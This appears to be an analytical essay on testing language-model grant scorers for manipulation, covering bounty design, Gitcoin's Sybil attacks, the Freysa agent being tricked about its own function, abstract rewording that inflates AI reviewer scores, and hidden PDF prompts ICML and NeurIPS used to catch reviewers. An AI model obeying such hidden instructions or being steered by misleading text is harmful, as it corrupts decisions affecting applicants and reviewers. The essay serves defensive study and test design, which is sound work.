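A funder that wants people to attack its scoring system will usually have to reward them, and they will do more of whatever earns the reward. The funder could pay them for information about a weakness or for beating the scorer, for example by raising a score by an agreed amount. Or it could offer no fee and let anyone who beats the system keep the grant.

These rewards can go to different people. A tester who makes 140 paired runs with a hidden instruction and finds no gain in score has given the funder information without beating the system. An applicant who wins a grant with a hidden instruction has beaten the system, but the funder learns nothing unless someone catches him.

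The case for paying only for information has three premises:

1. A grant won by manipulation is a grant taken from another applicant.
2. Payment by the amount captured buys larger attacks.
3. A public prize for beating the scorer teaches other people the technique.

### How well the premises hold

With a fixed budget, the first premise nearly follows from arithmetic, but it holds only on average. In the earlier example with 100 applicants, a lone manipulator won about 29 per cent of the time and would have won 20 per cent of the time without manipulating, so only about one in three of his wins displaced another applicant. Nobody could tell which ones from the list of results, so a funder that let manipulators keep their grants would regularly be giving them money that other applicants would have won. It could compensate the displaced applicants from its reserves, but that would leave less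 money for a later round.

The second premise depends on how information and harm grow with the size of an attack. If a tester manipulates four times as many applications, the uncertainty about the average gain halves, while the number of awards at risk roughly quadruples. Suppose the funder pays the tester 10 per cent of the value of each £50,000 grant he wins. One grant earns him £5,000 and 20 earn him £100,000, although the funder learns almost nothing from the last few. He also has a reason to attack the programme with the biggest grants instead of the one with the weakest scorer. Some effects appear only at scale, such as the gain shrinking when many applicants use the same trick, but a funder can study those by simulation.

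The third premise is the weakest. An organiser can keep the winning entry secret, so a prize for success needn't spread the technique. A better reason not to pay for success alone is that it may be luck. If scores were as noisy as the baseline in Thorne and colleagues' EPSRC study, and the noise followed a bell curve, rescoring an unchanged application would raise its score by at least a point about one time in five. A prize for a one-point gain would therefore often go to someone who hadn't found a working technique.

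### Gitcoin's live rounds

Gitcoin, an online platform that funds open-source software and other public projects, has published unusually detailed accounts of manipulation in live grant rounds. For most of its history, it scored projects with a formula that counted donations, so these accounts are evidence about incentives but show little about how easily a language model can be fooled.

The formula, called quadratic funding, comes from *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). If donors give a project the sums c₁, c₂ and so on, the project should receive

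F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

Gitcoin uses a fixed matching pool to pay each project the difference between F and its total donations, scaled to fit the pool. If one person gives $16, F is 16 and the project gets no match. If 16 people give $1 each, F is 256 and the match is $240 before scaling. One person can get the same match by giving $1 from each of 16 accounts, which is called a Sybil attack.

Gitcoin's *Red Team vs Blue Team* describes the grant rounds as "giant red team / blue team exercises" with real value at stake. The comparison is loose, because most of the attackers had no permission and reported nothing.

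The ninth round closed in March 2021 with a matching pool of about $500,000. In its brief on the results, Gitcoin (2022) lists fake accounts, a project that impersonated another, and projects that promised tokens to their donors. Some people also wrote scripts to donate small sums from many addresses, apparently hoping for an "airdrop", in which a project gives free tokens to past supporters.

Gitcoin's software flagged 26,911 contributions from 1,995 people as possible fraud. The company then calculated each project's match with and without those contributions and paid whichever was higher, which brought the total to $533,000. The extra $33,014, which Gitcoin called the "fraud tax", was the amount that other projects would have earned from unflagged contributions if the flagged ones had not counted.

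So the projects that gained from suspected fraud kept the money, and Gitcoin compensated the others from a reserve meant for future rounds. It argued that a flag was not proof and that it had no time to investigate so many cases. This was fair to the accused, but it let the attackers keep their profit. Gitcoin might also have been able to afford an investigation. In later rounds it paid reviewers $1 to $4.39 per account evaluated, and at those rates checking all 1,995 people once would have cost about $2,000 to $8,800. But it did not yet have trained reviewers.

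Gitcoin reported that the fraud tax fell to $14,350 in the tenth round, or 2.1 per cent of the matching pool. Bernardineli's *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 11* (2021) put it at $5,787, or 0.6 per cent, for the eleventh. The stewards, community members who ratify the results, then voted to stop paying it. Gitcoin's *A Community Based Roadmap for Sybil Detection Across Web 3* (2022) says this was to remove the attackers' incentive. After the vote, suspected fake accounts no longer affected how Gitcoin divided the pool.

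Fake accounts did not become less common. The later figures come from Bernardineli's *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* and Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief*.

| Round | Accounts flagged | Estimated share of accounts that were fake |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 853 | 6.4% |
| 12 | 8,100 | 16.4% |
| 13 | 2,071 | 14.1% |
| 14 | 16,073 | 22.1% |

These estimates are shaky. Bernardineli also gives 26.3 per cent for the twelfth round, using a different way of counting accounts that reviewers had already excluded. The attackers might have taken more without the vote, so the rise doesn't show that the vote was a mistake. Gitcoin attributes much of the activity in the fourteenth round to people hoping for airdrops. Their reward would come from the projects, so Gitcoin could not remove it by changing its own payments.

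The fourteenth round also shows how hard it can be to measure a live attack. Gitcoin flagged 16,073 accounts but estimated that only about 9,900 were fake, with an upper limit of 11,247. Even at that limit, at least 4,800 of the flagged accounts belonged to genuine donors. Gitcoin partly blamed a cut in human evaluations, from 12,000 in the previous round to 3,000, which had saved between $10,000 and $15,000. It claimed to have prevented a fraud tax of $879,000. Genuine donors had presumably tried to direct some of that money, although Gitcoin thought the excess flags had probably made no material difference to the results.

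### What Gitcoin changed later

Even when fake accounts are banned, a large group of real people who support one another's projects can draw money away from smaller groups if the matching pool is fixed, as Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) show in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*. They interviewed eight volunteers who managed rounds, and six complained that the formula rewarded popularity too heavily. The team designed a replacement that reduces a project's match when its donors have similar donation patterns. They report that Gitcoin has used the new formula in 89 per cent of its grant rounds since it was introduced, distributing just over $4 million.

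Before adopting the new formula for its twentieth round, Gitcoin tested it offline in a simulation that moved no money. In *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*, Joel_m and umarkhaneth took the donation records of a finished round with just over 4,000 donors. For each project, they split the donations of the ten largest donors among up to 100 invented accounts each, then recalculated the match. In the worst case, 1,000 extra accounts raised a project's share of the funding by 0.2 percentage points, much less than under the old formula.

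No version of quadratic funding can completely prevent donors from gaining by splitting a donation among several accounts. If splitting never helped, the formula would have to treat any two donors as if they were one person with two accounts. By the same reasoning, it would have to treat all donors as one person, who would get no match. A funder that insisted on a formula that never rewarded splitting would therefore have to give up matching.

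Gitcoin's *GG23 Sybil Resistance Strategy* keeps the new formula and combines it with a model that uses an account's transaction history to predict whether its owner is genuine. Gitcoin later used six funding mechanisms at once in its October 2025 round, which will make trends in manipulation harder to follow.

Gitcoin has also begun to use language models. It announced on its forum that it had developed Checker, a tool that evaluates applications automatically. Gitcoin's *GG23 — AI ImpactQF & Regen Coordination* describes a $96,000 round for 50 projects in which two AI models helped assess impact. Projects in such rounds have a reason both to recruit donors and to tailor their text to the models.

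### Whether real stakes are worth their cost

Gitcoin's history also provides the best argument against paying only for information. People who hope to make real money try things that hired testers overlook. A tester told to attack the matching pool would have had little reason to set up thousands of accounts in the hope of a token that might never exist. Joel_m and umarkhaneth concede that their simulations covered only some strategies, and that the new detection model may look good partly because no attacker has had a chance to game it yet. Defenders of live contests can add that a funder pays for this effort only if an attack succeeds.

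This argument seems right that staged tests miss things, especially attacks whose rewards come from somewhere else. But a funder can learn from real attackers without letting them keep the money. Its live rounds will attract them anyway, and it can inspect suspicious applications and audit a random sample of the rest. Gitcoin kept discovering new motives and methods after it stopped paying the fraud tax. For example, it found that influencers were being paid to say that a project was likely to do an airdrop.

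Live attacks also produce poor data. The attacker doesn't give the funder a log of the attack or an honest version of the application to compare it with. Joel_m and umarkhaneth say they have no "answer sheet" of confirmed humans and fakes, so they judged their defences partly by whether money moved towards projects that a colleague considered legitimate. In a staged test, the tester knows which applications are manipulated.

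When an attack succeeds, other applicants lose awards, though they never agreed to take part in a security test. The claim that the funder pays nothing is therefore wrong unless those applicants' losses don't matter. A funder that wants determined attackers should bear the cost itself.

### Winner-keeps-the-pot games and sandboxed contests

Freysa, a game launched in November 2024, avoids that complaint. An AI agent controlled a pot of money and had instructions not to release it, and players paid to send messages trying to persuade it to do so. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*, the first message cost $10, the price rose by 0.78 per cent with each later message, up to a limit of $4,500, and 70 per cent of the fees went into the pot. After 482 messages, a player misled the agent about what one of its functions did and won $47,316.

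*AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), an entry in an OECD incident database that does not represent the organisation's official views, classes the transfer as harm to property. That seems odd, since every player had paid for a chance to take the money. No player deserved the prize on merit, so the winner did not displace a more deserving player, as a manipulative grant applicant displaces a more deserving applicant.

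Freysa is a bad model for testing a grant-scoring system. According to the published formula, the last message cost about $420 and the players paid about $53,000 in total. The losers therefore paid for the prize, even though their failed messages provided most of the evidence about what the agent could withstand.

The game also rewarded waiting. Each message from someone else added 70 per cent of its price to the pot but raised the next price by only 0.78 per cent, so the gain from waiting was about 90 times the extra fee. Near the end, a player with a trick that was sure to work would have done better to hold it back unless they thought the next message had more than about a 0.6 per cent chance of winning. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but the incentive is a problem for a funder, who wants to hear about a weakness early. Because the contest was public, The Block also explained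 the winning technique in its report, and anyone could then try it on other systems.

In a sandboxed contest, the organiser sets the prize fund beforehand and entrants attack only a copy or a simulation, so a successful attack releases no money beyond the prize. Gray Swan's hijacking contest put no grants at risk and drew more than 500 times as many attempts as Freysa received messages. The comparison is loose because the targets differed and Freysa charged for every message, but funders evidently don't need to risk grant money to attract many participants.

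A funder could run a similar contest on synthetic applications. It would do best to pay for entries that still raise scores when the system is run again, and to keep the winning text private until it has fixed the flaw.

### The price of disclosure

Someone who finds a weakness can report it, use it or sell it. Suppose it raises an applicant's chance of winning a £50,000 grant, the size of CRANE's largest awards, by 9.5 percentage points, about the same advantage as in the earlier example. It is then worth 9.5 per cent of £50,000, or £4,750, to one applicant in one round. This calculation treats grant money as income. Applicants have to spend most of it on research, so the true value may be lower, or it may be higher if the grant decides whether an applicant keeps their job.

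The weakness is worth more if it lasts. If it has an 80 per cent chance of surviving from each round to the next, the discoverer can expect to use it five times, which makes it worth £23,750. He could make even more by selling it. In the 100-applicant example, each of ten manipulators gains 8.3 percentage points, worth £4,150, so he could charge ten customers up to £41,500 in total. With 50 customers, each gains only 4.2 points, but the total rises to £105,000.

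A funder can't sensibly match those sums. Fortunately, misuse also carries risks. Let V be what the discoverer would gain from misuse, d the chance that the funder catches him, and L what he would then lose in addition to the gain, such as his right to apply again. If he cares only about money, a bounty b persuades him to report when

b > (1 − d)V − dL.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the funder catches one manipulator in ten and that being caught costs £20,000. For an applicant who would use the weakness once, the right-hand side is £4,275 − £2,000, so any bounty above £2,275 is enough. For a seller with ten customers, the bounty would have to be over £35,000.

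The funder could instead improve its checks. If it caught three in ten and being caught cost £100,000, selling would lose the seller £950 on average, and the bounty would need to cover only the work of writing a report. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* takes the same approach to fraud and recommends penalties much larger than the sum stolen, because fraud may go undetected. If the funder catches only one in ten, the penalty has to exceed nine times the gain, or £42,750 on a gain of £4,750.

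Penalties that severe are defensible only when the funder has proved the manipulation. Gitcoin's fourteenth round showed that a detector's flag is far from proof, and a funder that fined everyone it flagged would ruin honest applicants.

High bounties also cause problems, such as testers hoarding the weaknesses they find. Suppose a funder pays £1,000 for a weakness found before launch and £5,000 for one found afterwards, because the stakes are higher then. A tester who finds one early, and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that nobody else will report it first, expects £3,500 from waiting. If the tester waited, the funder would launch a system with a weakness that somebody already knew about. Paying the same amount before and after launch removes this incentive, and paying slightly more before launch would be better.

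Planted flaws are less likely but more serious. An engineer at the supplier could weaken a filter in a few minutes, tell a friend where to look and split the bounty. Half of £35,000 might tempt someone to risk his job, but half of £2,500 probably wouldn't. Reviewers with inside knowledge are a similar risk. Gitcoin's roadmap warns that an attacker who became a reviewer could learn how to get around its safeguards. A funder should exclude the supplier's staff and their associates from the bounty, and keep every version of the software so it can check when a flaw appeared.

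### Payment terms and hard cases

These considerations suggest five terms:

- Pay for findings that are reproducible, new and explained.
- Pay for well-documented failures to break the system.
- Cap each payment, however much grant money is at risk.
- Bar testers from any round that their findings could affect.
- Delay publication until the funder has made a correction.

If two testers independently report the same trick in the same week, it is reasonable to pay a small fee for the second report, provided the tester's log shows that he worked alone. A strict rule would exclude the second report because it isn't new, but overlap between independent testers helps a funder estimate how many attack families remain undiscovered. The fee should stay small because a larger one could encourage two friends to find one trick and report it twice.

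A tester might also find that an innocuous phrase raises scores by 0.3 points but not know why. The funder can pay part of the fee once fresh runs reproduce the gain, and the rest to whoever identifies the cause. It shouldn't withhold the whole fee until someone explains the gain, since applicants could already be using the phrase.

Paying for failed attempts invites lazy work, such as an invoice for five runs that showed no change. The two sides should therefore agree on the design before the test starts, including the smallest gain it must be able to detect. Gitcoin set a useful precedent by paying reviewers for each evaluation, whatever they concluded. In the fourteenth round, it also gave the people who reviewed grant applications a bonus for quality. If Gitcoin had instead paid reviewers a share of the fraud they found, they would have had a reason to accuse genuine donors.

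A dishonest tester could still find a weakness, report failure, collect the fee and exploit the weakness himself. The fee for a finding must therefore exceed the fee for a failure by more than he could expect to gain from misuse. With the figures above, a failure fee of £1,000 requires a finding fee of more than £3,275. A finding fee of £3,000 would make concealment slightly more profitable than honesty. The funder can also rerun a random sample of the logged attempts, but a tester who leaves the successful attempt out of the log will pass that check.

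The cap is hardest to defend when the grants are large. If the same weakness applied to awards of £1 million, it would be worth £95,000 to one applicant, and a tester offered £5,000 might feel cheated. But finding it would take no more work than in a small scheme, and a fee that rose with the awards would again pay testers to concentrate on the largest ones. The funder can protect itself more cheaply by suspending the automated score as soon as it confirms the report, which makes the weakness worthless. With a cap, the funder will still lose some reports from people willing to sell what they find, and it has to rely on detection and penalties in those cases.

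A funder can easily justify barring the testers it hires from the round, since they know the condition when they sign up. Now suppose an ordinary applicant notices while drafting that one change makes a home-made imitation of the scorer behave strangely, and reports it before the deadline. Barring her would cost her a 20 per cent chance of £50,000, worth £10,000 on average, and the bounty might be only £2,500, so she would be better off saying nothing. The funder should let her apply and have only people assess her application, so that the weakness can't help her.

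If an applicant wins a grant with a trick and then reports it, the funder should accept the information, pay him nothing for it and withdraw the award. If he could keep the grant and also collect a bounty, everyone who found a weakness would have a reason to use it before reporting it. The funder should withdraw the award even if the unmanipulated application would have won, as it probably would in about two cases out of three. Otherwise he would lose nothing by using the trick in rounds where he turned out not to need it. The money should go to the applicant who would have been funded in his place.

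Few winners will come forward on those terms. Even if the funder promises not to ban them, they would be giving up £50,000 to avoid a small chance of being caught. A colleague who knows about the trick is a more likely source, and the funder can pay her as long as it still withdraws the award. Otherwise the winner could ask her to report the trick, split the bounty with her and keep the grant.

### When to publish

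If a funder publishes a working trick before blocking it, more applicants will use it. In the 100-applicant example, with awards worth £50,000, the loss to honest applicants rises from about £4,500 with one manipulator to £41,500 with ten.

Telling all the applicants about the trick would remove the advantage only if they all used it. Some would refuse on principle, so the policy would most harm the people the funder least wants to punish.

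The forum thread *LLMs assisting badgeholders* discusses the use of language models in the grant programme of Optimism, a blockchain network. One contributor argues that a scoring system should remain secure even if its model and prompts are public. This is a sound aim, because applicants may discover those details anyway. It supports publishing how a system works once it has withstood informed attackers, but not publishing a trick known to work on a system still in use.

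A supplier could take a year to make a correction while the tester stays silent, so the funder should agree on a final date in advance, no later than the opening of its next round. If the correction isn't ready by then, the funder stops using the automated score, and the tester is free to publish. The tester should receive the fee when the funder confirms the finding, so that a slow supplier can't hold up payment.

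When a trick is already circulating on a public forum by the time the tester reports it, keeping quiet mainly protects the applicants who have read the forum. The funder should immediately suspend the score, announce the suspension, and have people reassess any application whose result the trick could have changed. Honest applicants need to know that the round is being corrected, but they don't need the technical details, so the funder can leave those until later.

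## Testing without deceiving or harming applicants

Most of the tests described so far can run on a copy of the scoring system, where nobody's grant depends on the result. A copy leaves out the submission portal, the supplier's latest update and the people who read the scores, so a funder may also want to test the system during a real competition. The funder can choose from four settings, each of which exposes more of the real process than the one before it.

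| Setting | What it adds | Who bears the cost | Who could consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline copy | Whether a manipulation raises scores at all | The funder and the testers | The system's owner, and the authors of any real applications used |
| Replay of a closed round | Which real awards would have changed | Past applicants whose proposals the testers read | Those applicants |
| Parallel run whose scores decide nothing | How the installed system handles what people submit now | Current applicants, whose text gets an extra use | Current applicants |
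| Covert submissions to a live round | Whether staff, reviewers and panel would notice | Reviewers, and any applicants who lose a place | Only the funder, since telling the others would spoil the test |

Testers can establish that a trick works, and measure how well, on an offline copy of the scoring system without submitting anything to anyone. In paper review, *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) found that superficially rewording a paper's abstract raised one AI reviewer's rating by 1.31 points out of ten and another's by 0.88. The strongest attack succeeded about 38 per cent of the time, and more than half the time when the AI had first suggested rejection. It took about five minutes and $1 per paper, and the attacker did not need to know which model would review the paper.

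A replay adds the real field of competitors but raises a confidentiality problem. CRANE, for example, promised to share proposals only with its management team and peer reviewers, so outside testers would need the applicants' permission to read them. The funder's own staff can score the whole round and give the testers only the scores. The testers then need to read only the applications they will alter, and 22 were enough in the earlier design. The funder should ask for permission after announcing the awards, because an applicant who is still waiting for a decision may be afraid to refuse.

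In a parallel run, the software scores current applications while people decide the awards without seeing its scores. This can uncover tricks that no tester thought of. But applicants have little reason to game the score if the funder tells them it won't affect awards, and hinting that it might would deceive them. A funder that already uses automated scores can avoid this problem by running a corrected version in the background. Applicants still have their usual motives because the version in use affects awards, and anyone can opt out of the background run without losing anything.

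The background run may reveal a hidden instruction in a real application, but the funder has promised that the run will not affect any decisions. The call for applications should therefore state that the funder will investigate hidden instructions however it finds them. A person can then inspect the file and hear the applicant's explanation without using the background score.

Covert submissions involve more people in the deception than a tester might expect. CRANE required a lead applicant to be a full member employed at an eligible organisation. Applicants had to name everyone on the project in an expression of interest, 18 days before the main deadline, and could not change the names later. A responsible officer of the university also had to sign a letter. A covert tester would have had to fake the membership, the team and the letter, or involve colleagues and a university administrator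 in the deception.

### Hidden prompts at two conferences

In 2026, two large machine learning conferences ran covert tests during live reviewing to find reviewers who used AI when the rules forbade it.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. Policy A banned it, and Policy B allowed it for understanding papers and polishing reviews. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, who include the conference's programme chairs, describe how they enforced the ban. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. The chance of picking a given pair was below one in ten billion, so a review containing both was very strong evidence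 that the reviewer had given the file to a model.

The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 Policy A reviewers, about 1 per cent of all reviews. A person checked every case, partly to clear reviewers who had noticed the instruction and were only reporting it. The organisers estimated the chance of having wrongly flagged even one review at 0.0001. Their method was far less prone to false flags than the detectors of hidden text discussed earlier, because they knew exactly what they had planted.

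The count is much weaker evidence of how common the practice was. In trials before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80 per cent of the time. At a rate of 80 per cent, 795 detections would imply about 1,000 reviews pasted in without editing. A reviewer who rewrote the model's text could have escaped detection, and Agarwal and colleagues accept that they may have caught only the most careless reviewers.

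ICML requires some authors to review in return for having their own papers considered. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were under this requirement and had papers under review. The conference rejected their 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions. It deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. The penalties also affected people who had broken no rule, because co-authors lost their papers and the chairs handling other people's papers had to look for replacement reviewers.

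The organisers justify this by consent. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to review under Policy A, and ICML (2026) had reviewers confirm in the review form that breaking their assigned policy could lead to the rejection of their own papers. However, under ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, anyone with a co-authored paper requiring Policy A also had to be willing to follow it. Reviewers had also agreed only to follow the rule and had not agreed to be tested covertly. Still, reviewers who broke the rule have a weak complaint about being caught, because they had promised to follow it and knew the penalty.

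The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) then hid prompts of its own in papers under review, with advice from Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Sören Auer, a computer scientist with eight papers to review, saw the hidden text when he converted one to a Word document. He assumed the authors had put it there and rejected the paper, but withdrew his objection after finding a prompt in a second paper and reading a Reddit discussion about the prompts.

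His inference was reasonable. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook strictly prohibits prompt injection by authors, so a reviewer who found an injected prompt would naturally blame them. The committee told The Transmitter that it was replying to reviewers who noticed the prompts and asking them not to penalise the papers. But a reviewer who lowers a score without reporting the prompt will never get that message, and the authors will never know why they did badly. Auer thinks other papers may have lost marks this way, though nobody has published a count.

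ICML guarded against this mistake by telling reviewers to report any suspected injection and review the rest of the paper as normal. Two days into the reviewing period, it added that it would not penalise authors for prompts meant only to detect AI use.

More broadly, Auer argues that a trap "presumes bad faith" and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's version of her own paper. She calls the method a "poor mechanism" that does not address the larger problems of peer review. Shah replies that it works and that researchers, who are tired of reviews pasted from AI, have overwhelmingly supported it.

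The NeurIPS committee declined to discuss the prompts in detail because doing so would make them less effective. This is a fair point, but it is weakened by ICML's experience, where the method was public for almost the whole reviewing period and still caught 506 people. NeurIPS could have announced that some files contained planted text, without revealing the phrases, and spared authors the suspicion. It would have caught fewer reviewers, but partly because some would have stopped using AI, which was the purpose of the rule. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging the risk of false accusations. The phrases The Transmitter quotes are ordinary enough that an honest reviewer could use one by chance and be accused, unless the committee required several together.

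A conference can also enforce such rules without altering authors' files. ICLR (2026), another machine learning conference, relied largely on flagging reviews that a model had probably written and on finding references to publications that don't exist. But a judgment that a model probably wrote a review is a poor basis for punishing someone, and ICML deliberately avoided general detectors of AI text.

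### Testing people and testing software

The best argument for the conference prompts is that no honest alternative would have produced the same information. Reviewers behave better when they know someone is watching, and nobody can copy a reviewer to test offline. Neither reason applies to a scoring program. A funder can copy it, feed it manipulated applications and learn how it responds without misleading anyone.

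A funder may reasonably keep the date of a test from its supplier, because a supplier that knew which applications were tests could route them to a better model. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests. The funder can include a right to run unannounced tests in the contract, so that the supplier has agreed to them in general.

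The two kinds of test also put different people at risk. ICML's instruction called for two phrases and was not meant to change the verdict, and the penalties fell mainly on people who had broken a promise. A test of a scorer is meant to change the verdict, so if it goes wrong in a live round, it harms applicants who made no such promise and did nothing wrong.

A funder that copied the conference method to police its human reviewers could harm applicants if its automated scorer also received the planted text, because the scorer might treat the text as cheating by the applicant. The review system built by Teo and colleagues did this in most of the cases where it detected hidden instructions. To avoid this, the funder would have to give the scorer clean files and send the marked ones only to reviewers.

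A scoring test needs to account for human reviewers when they see the machine's score and may defer to it. Researchers can study this deference with the reviewers' knowledge. NeurIPS (2026) designed a separate experiment in which reviewers work without AI, with an AI assistant and little guidance, or with the assistant and more structured guidance, with the condition chosen at random for each paper. Area chairs judge the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. Only reviewers and authors who consent take part, the organisers replace all identities with random strings, and participants can contact a university ethics board. Requiring consent seems worthwhile, even though volunteers may be more careful than other reviewers and the results could therefore understate how much people defer.

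### Two older deceptions

In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used invented names to send deliberately flawed patches to the developers of Linux, a free operating system. They wanted to show that someone could slip a security weakness into open-source software through a change that looked helpful. They said they alerted the developers before anyone could add a flawed patch to the code. They applied for ethics review only after sending the patches, and the university's ethics board then judged that the study was not research on people.

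The developers, many of them volunteers, disagreed. In April 2021, after the same group sent more poor patches, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the university. Volunteers then rechecked more than 400 earlier patches from its staff and students and found most of them sound. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, and the university suspended the work.

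Wu and Lu presented the experiment as proof that the attack was feasible, but the Linux Foundation's advisory board concluded that developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch. An authorised test with a log kept by a third party would at least have settled what happened. The ethics board's decision is also a warning to funders, because the researchers' method consisted of misleading particular people and using up their time, even though they collected no personal data.

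John Bohannon's 2013 sting for the journal *Science* is easier to defend. He wrote versions of a fake paper about a cancer drug, with errors that a competent reviewer should have spotted, and sent them to 304 open-access journals under invented names. By the time he published his results, 157 had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. He withdrew each accepted paper before publication. An association of open-access publishers expelled two members whose journals had accepted it, and a directory of open-access journals tightened its entry rules. Critics objected that he had tested no subscription journals, so the results couldn't show that open access was to blame.

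Deception was probably the only way to expose a journal that publishes anything for a fee, because such a journal would hardly have agreed to the test. The test also burdened reviewers at conscientious journals, who spent hours on a worthless manuscript. The fake paper took nobody's place, since an online journal can usually publish one more paper without dropping another, but a fake application that wins a grant displaces a real applicant.

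### Conditions for a live test

Fake applications can cause this harm even if testers withdraw them before the panel makes awards. Suppose that a triage tool rejects the lower-scoring half of 100 real applications, so that 50 go forward. If the funder adds ten fake ones and all ten score well, 55 of the 110 go forward, but only 45 of them are real, so five applicants lose their chance before the testers withdraw anything. Fakes can do similar damage when reviewers compare applications, because a strong fake makes the real ones look weaker.

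A funder should therefore let a test into a live round only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone with authority over the competition has approved it in writing.
2. An ethics committee independent of the funder and the supplier has reviewed it.
3. Test applications leave before anyone, or any software, ranks the field or sends applications to reviewers.
4. The funder recalculates the round without them and confirms that no real applicant's outcome has changed.
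5. Testers read no real proposal without its author's permission, and send none to an outside company's model without the same permission.
6. The funder tells applicants, reviewers and staff about the test once it has announced the awards.
7. The remedy, and the money for it, are in place before the test starts.

Calling the exercise a routine security check shouldn't exempt a funder from the second condition. People can lose time or money whatever the exercise is called, so the funder should decide by who could be hurt. ICML's account of its prompts mentions no ethics review, presumably because the organisers saw them as enforcement. NeurIPS sends its experiments to an ethics board, but its handbook doesn't make clear whether that covers the hidden prompts.

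A funder need not wait long to disclose a test. ICML published its account six days after the deadline for reviews. The funder can name the synthetic applications and describe the kind of manipulation they contained, while leaving out anything that would help someone repeat a trick it hasn't yet blocked.

Anyone whom the test pushed below a cutoff should go forward to the next stage, and the funder should use a reserve to pay for any resulting award. An applicant who gained a place by accident should keep it, because they did nothing wrong. Under its call, CRANE could hold back some of its funds, so there is precedent for a reserve. However, the call included no procedure for reassessment, and CRANE promised one only after the complaints, when the first projects were due to start.

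These conditions remove most of the advantages of covert submissions. If no reviewer reads a test application, the test can't show whether reviewers would notice the manipulation. Funders can study that with consenting reviewers and old proposals. The live round is still useful for checking that the installed system gives the same scores as the copy that passed the earlier tests. If scores are averaged over ten runs and are as noisy as in Thorne and colleagues' baseline, 14 synthetic applications would usually reveal a uniform difference of 0.3 points. Testers can submit these applications through the ordinary portal and withdraw them after scoring, before the funder calculates the cutoff.

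### Testers whom the funder turns away

If a funder refuses to let anyone test its system, perhaps because it fears embarrassment, outside researchers can still build an imitation from the published criteria and attack it with synthetic applications, which requires nobody's permission. Gal's attack worked without knowledge of the reviewing model, so a result from an imitation may well apply to the real system. But the funder can always reply that its system is different, and researchers can't disprove this without access.

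The argument for legally protecting researchers who test these systems starts with the funder's conflict of interest. Applicants can't inspect the system that scores their applications, and a bad result would embarrass the funder that could permit the test. Researchers also depend on funders for their living, which gives them a reason to keep quiet even where the law protects them. Governments have accepted part of this argument in computer security. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. To qualify, the research must be designed to avoid harm. The policy doesn't prevent civil lawsuits, and it wouldn't stop a funder from banning a researcher from its competitions.

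The argument against legal protection for testers is that applicants caught manipulating a scoring system could claim they were testing it in good faith. In 2025, when readers found hidden instructions in 18 manuscripts on a preprint site, one author defended them as a legitimate check on whether reviewers were using AI. But some of the instructions demanded a positive review, which isn't necessary to detect AI use.

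Requiring outside testers to file a sealed plan with a third party beforehand, and to give up any award, would deal with most false claims, but it would not protect other applicants. Only the funder can remove a fake application before triage or recalculate the ranking, so even an honest outsider's test may take another applicant's place.

It therefore seems right to protect outside testers who work on imitations, and applicants who report a flaw they noticed while applying honestly. They should be protected from both prosecution and retaliation in later grant competitions. This protection should not extend to covert submissions in a competition with a fixed budget. If a funder that distributes public money refuses all testing, a public auditor with the power to demand a copy of the system could authorise the test instead. That would deal with the funder's conflict of interest without putting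 other applicants at risk. Bohannon's deception is easier to forgive partly because he had no such auditor to turn to.
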